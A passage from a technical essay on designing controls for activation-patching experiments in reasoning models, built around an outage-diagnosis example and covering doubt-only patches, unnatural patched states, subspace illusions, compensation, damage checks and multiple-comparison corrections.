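*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* shows how strong this effect can be. The experimenters had three models with 32 billion parameters rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, then subtracted the mean low-confidence state from the mean high-confidence state to get a confidence direction. Subtracting this direction at a proposed answer raised the probability of continuing with a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 0.36 to 0.42. Within each model, the directions from five sets of problems had cosine similarities of at least 0.85, so the same direction seems to represent doubt about quite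 different things.

However, doubt does not necessarily revive an alternative. Without steering, 84% to 89% of the runs contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed it about five to nine times on average, so reconsidering evidently led back to the first answer most of the time. These were maths, science and general-knowledge questions with one right answer. Renewed doubt could have more effect when a model is diagnosing an outage whose evidence fits three causes.

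The control is a *doubt-only patch*. The experimenter removes any part of the confidence direction that lies along the directions for A, B and C, then subtracts the remainder at the same layer and token. The experimenter should adjust the strength of this patch until the model is as likely to backtrack as it is after the real patch. Matching the real patch's length is not enough, because two equally long vectors can produce very different amounts of doubt.

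| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Doubt-only patch | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Certificate patch | 62% | 33% | 5% |

The certificate patch passes in this example because B rises well above its level under doubt alone, while C does not change. If the certificate patch had also raised C to 14%, part of B's rise would probably be due to doubt. A small rise in C would not invalidate the result, since recovering one neglected cause may reasonably lead the model to consider others.

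The evidence test alone can't rule out doubt, because a doubting model may pay fresh attention to both new log lines. It would help to add a line that favours the disk, which could show that writes are failing while reads still succeed. The incident record lists this pattern for 60% of disk outages and 10% of the others. If the patch makes the model respond to this line as strongly as to the midnight line, the patch has made the model reconsider the whole question, not just B.

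### States the model never produces

Reinstatement is meant to put the model in an unusual state. In the earlier numerical example, the recipient had a reading of 2.0 for A and 0.2 for B, the donor had 0.5 and 1.4, and the corrected patch produced 2.0 and 1.4. Each value is ordinary, but the model may never have had both at once. If so, its response is weak evidence of how it normally treats a rival hypothesis.

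Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a circle to show how combining parts of natural states can produce a state the model would not naturally produce. Suppose the model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They show that such a combination exists for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

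They also measured the problem in practice for three common methods: adding a difference in means, rebuilding a state with a sparse autoencoder, and exchanging a trained subspace. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to match another. For all three methods, patched states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other.

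#### A pathway that only the patch activates

A patched state outside the natural range can be harmless, because later layers may ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show what happens when later layers respond to it. The network's three hidden units add up to a score, which is positive for one class of inputs ("yes") and zero for the other ("no"). Each class has two kinds of input, and the patch adds the difference between the class averages to a "no" state.

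| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both kinds of "no" input into "yes", but for the first kind it does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. When Grant and colleagues moved that patched state to the nearest point between the two natural "yes" states, unit 3 switched off and the score fell to zero.

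That nearest point is exactly halfway between two real "yes" states, but the network does not score it as a "yes". An average of good donors can therefore be a bad donor. The same problem could affect any direction for B that comes from averaging over many incidents.

A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gave the expected answer until another input passed a threshold. The network then gave a third answer, which that input alone would not have been strong enough to produce. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and testing the patch in different contexts. The evidence conditions already vary the context a little, and running them on differently worded incidents would vary it more.

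#### Measuring it in the outage case

The experimenter can collect natural states at the ends of sentences from many incidents, including ones where the model is weighing two causes, and hold some out. Patched states should be no further from their nearest neighbours among the remaining natural states than the held-out states are from theirs. If no natural state combines a strong A with a strong B, the experimenter should lower $\alpha$ or accept that the test concerns a state the model does not reach without patching.

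The measurement is worth repeating in later layers. A full replacement can pass at the patched layer because the donor's state is natural in its own run, but it can still be unusual alongside the cached states around it, which come from a different text.

There is some evidence that smaller divergence makes an intervention more reliable. On synthetic data, Grant and colleagues trained some subspaces only to produce the right behaviour and others only to keep patched states close to natural ones. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states was 0.032 for the first kind and 0.007 for the second, and the second kind worked better on classes left out of training. Across these experiments, divergence explained 73% of the variation in performance on those classes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they added a small penalty for divergence to the usual training for behaviour,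 which reduced divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They caution that a small distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

### Misleading subspaces

A patch restricted to a few directions can work even though those directions play no part in the model's normal behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this illusion and generalises patching from whole components to single directions and larger subspaces. The illusion arises when a direction combines a part that varies with the concept, but has no effect on later computation, with a dormant part. The dormant part can affect the output but has the same value for all normal inputs.

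A state with two coordinates is enough to show how this works. Let the first coordinate record whether the text has mentioned certificates, and suppose no later layer reads it. The second would push the model towards the certificate, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. The donor's state is $(1, 0)$ and the recipient's is $(0, 0)$. Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

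$$x_{\text{new}} = x + v\,v^{\top}(x_{\text{donor}} - x) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The second coordinate was 0 in both runs but is now 0.5, and the model moves towards the certificate. Replacing the whole state with the donor's would give $(1, 0)$ and would not affect the output. The patch has therefore given a record of the word "certificate" an influence on the answer it did not have before.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases in the original paper to the way its experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Grant and colleagues later connected the illusion to unnatural states, because if a dormant direction never varies across inputs, any movement along it takes the state outside its natural range.

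The experimenter can protect the outage experiment without settling this dispute. The difference in means between the two kinds of run would give the direction $(1, 0)$ in the example and avoid the illusion. The risk is greatest when a search picks whichever direction changes the answer most, because such a search favors dormant ingredients. It is sensible to remove from $P$ any directions along which natural states hardly vary. Full replacement at the same site is a useful comparison because it brings in all of the donor's support for B and usually weakens A too. If the restricted patch works and full replacement doesn't, the result is suspect.

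### Compensation by later layers

Later layers respond to a patched state, so the final result depends on both the patch's contents and the model's response to them. The best-known evidence concerns removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite 2023 research on the so-called Hydra effect that found 70% compensation by backup components. Khemais has since formalised such redundancy, but it remains unclear how strongly a large reasoning model counteracts an added hypothesis.

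Compensation can make a successful patch look like a failure if later layers cancel most of what the patch adds. It could also produce a false success, because full replacement overwrites everything in the recipient's state. If that state included the clue about failed connections, backup components might retrieve the clue again and strengthen B in the process.

A sham patch that overwrites the same state without supplying B should trigger the same repair. If B's reading also rises in the later layers after the sham, the rise is not due to the donor's content. Path patching can then separate direct from indirect effects. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as letting a patch reach only one chosen later component while all the others keep their original values. In the outage case, it works for an answer score at a fixed point in the text but not for a diagnosis hundreds of tokens later, because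 the patched and unpatched runs have produced different text by then.

### Comments on the inserted idea

The model might also detect that something odd has happened. It could write "I'm not sure why I keep thinking about certificates", and this sentence would keep B in the context for every later token. The verdict may be the same as after a genuine reconsideration, but the model would have reached it by reacting to an intrusion.

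A judge who doesn't know which runs had the patch can look for remarks by the model on the idea in the patched, sham and unpatched continuations. Deleting the continuations that contain them would bias the comparison, because only the patched group would lose many. It is safer to report how common the remarks are and give the results with and without those continuations. If B's share rises only where the model remarks on the idea, the result does not show that the model weighs B in the normal way.

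Asking the model "Do you notice anything unusual?" is a more sensitive test, but the question could itself raise doubts, so it should be asked only in separate continuations that are excluded from the main result. Asking it after a router patch or an empty patch measures how often the model gives a false alarm.

### Damage elsewhere

A patch that brings back B may harm abilities in ways that don't show in the verdict. Tai checked for this by applying the patch to prompts without the misleading material. In the two settings Tai checked, none of 20 previously correct answers became wrong. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since no errors in 20 attempts is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 14%. In a separate small check, random states lowered Llama's refusal rate from 100% to 60%, so a disturbance can affect behaviour unrelated to arithmetic.

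For the outage, the experimenter can branch off after the patch and ask questions whose answers appear directly in the logs, such as which machine stopped writing its log, along with some unrelated questions. Accuracy should match that of the unpatched run. The experimenter can also easily check fluency by measuring how probable the patched continuations are under the unpatched model and by counting repetitions, unusually long answers and runs that never reach a verdict. Leaving out the runs without a verdict would make a damaging patch look less harmful than it is.

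The most informative check for damage uses incidents in which the evidence favors A. In the matched case with the valid certificate, the patched model may consider B again, but it should then find the log line that rules B out. In other incidents, the evidence could make A 95% likely, and the patched model should normally still name A. If it names B as often in these incidents as in the original one, the patch is pushing the model toward B regardless of the evidence.

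### Searching over many sites

Testing every combination of 32 layers, 10 tokens and 4 donors takes 1,280 patches. If none had a real effect, about 64 would pass a test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it from 0.05 to about 0.00004.

The best site also looks better than it is. Suppose that 16 layers all recover 40% of answers and the experimenter tests each on 30 problems. If the results were independent, the best layer would show about 56% on average, purely by luck. Something like this may have happened in Tai's study, where one layer chosen from a sweep recovered 60% of 30 answers and then 47% of 100 in a larger rerun. (It recovered only 1 of 20 in another small subset, which is hard to explain by selection alone.)

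Choosing sites on one set of incidents and confirming them on another avoids both issues. Tai repeatedly split the problems in half, selected all layers with at least 30% recovery in one half, and tested them in the other. In three of six settings, the selected layers beat the remaining layers by 18 to 45 points and the localisation remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The single best layer was much less stable. In the setting with the 45-point gap, it was never the same in both halves. The outage experiment should therefore confirm a band of neighbouring layers rather than a single layer.

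The sequential-patching study lacks this safeguard, since it chose its attention heads separately for each problem and scored them on the same problem. In one of its controls, disabling heads that had responded most to random activations cut accuracy from 66% to between 13% and 28%, while disabling randomly chosen heads cut it to 38%. This suggests that ranking components by their response to a patch finds fragile ones as well as those that carry the content of interest.

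#### Gradient shortcuts

Running 1,280 exact patches on many incidents takes a lot of compute, so researchers often screen sites with *attribution patching*. This method estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output at the current state. If $M$ is a score such as the log-odds of B against A, and $\delta$ is the change a patch would make, then

$$M(x+\delta) - M(x) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

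Attribution patching uses only the first term. The second term, in which $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, describes how the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose the absolute value of the second term divided by that of the first as a reliability score. For example, if the first term gives a rise of 0.8 nats and the second is −0.7, the ratio is about 0.9 and the sum, which is the better estimate, is only 0.1 nats.

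They found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network's response to the patch, not from the patched component itself. Corrections based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction. They instead screen every site with a low-compute method, flag those with a high ratio, and use the second term to recompute only the flagged sites. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

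Because a reinstatement patch is large, the higher-order terms that even this correction omits may matter. The shortcut also needs a score that changes smoothly, which a sampled diagnosis does not provide. The shortcut can help rank sites by an answer score, but the experimenter should run exact patches on the best candidates before using them. Running exact patches on a random sample of the rejected sites will help estimate how many good ones the screening missed.

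### A minimum set for the outage

| Control | The certificate patch passes if |
|---|---|
| Patch of nothing | The original continuation comes back with the same seed |
| Equal-sized sham, new for each incident | The real patch raises B's share and the sensitivity more |
| Router donor from another incident | B rises clearly less than with the real donor |
| Roles of B and C exchanged | Each patch raises its own cause |
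| Doubt-only patch | B rises more under the real patch, and C no more than under doubt |
| Distance from natural states | Patched states fall within the range of states set aside |
| Full replacement at the same site | It also moves the verdict towards B |
| Log line showing a valid certificate | The model still rejects B |
| Simple questions and fluency | Results match the unpatched run |
| New incidents, with all settings fixed | The effect is still there |

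The experimenter should start with the patch of nothing and the distance check, because they need very few samples and a failure in either makes the other results hard to interpret. The evidence test takes about a million tokens per incident. The router donor, the doubt-only patch and the exchanged roles can share its unpatched runs, so each needs only two more conditions, or half a million tokens. The exchanged roles also need one more unpatched condition, because their two log lines should favour C and A. With the evidence test included, these four patches take about 2.75 million tokens per incident. The equal-sized sham adds half a million if the experimenter also measures its sensitivity, which brings the total for 50 incidents to roughly 160 million tokens before the damage checks.
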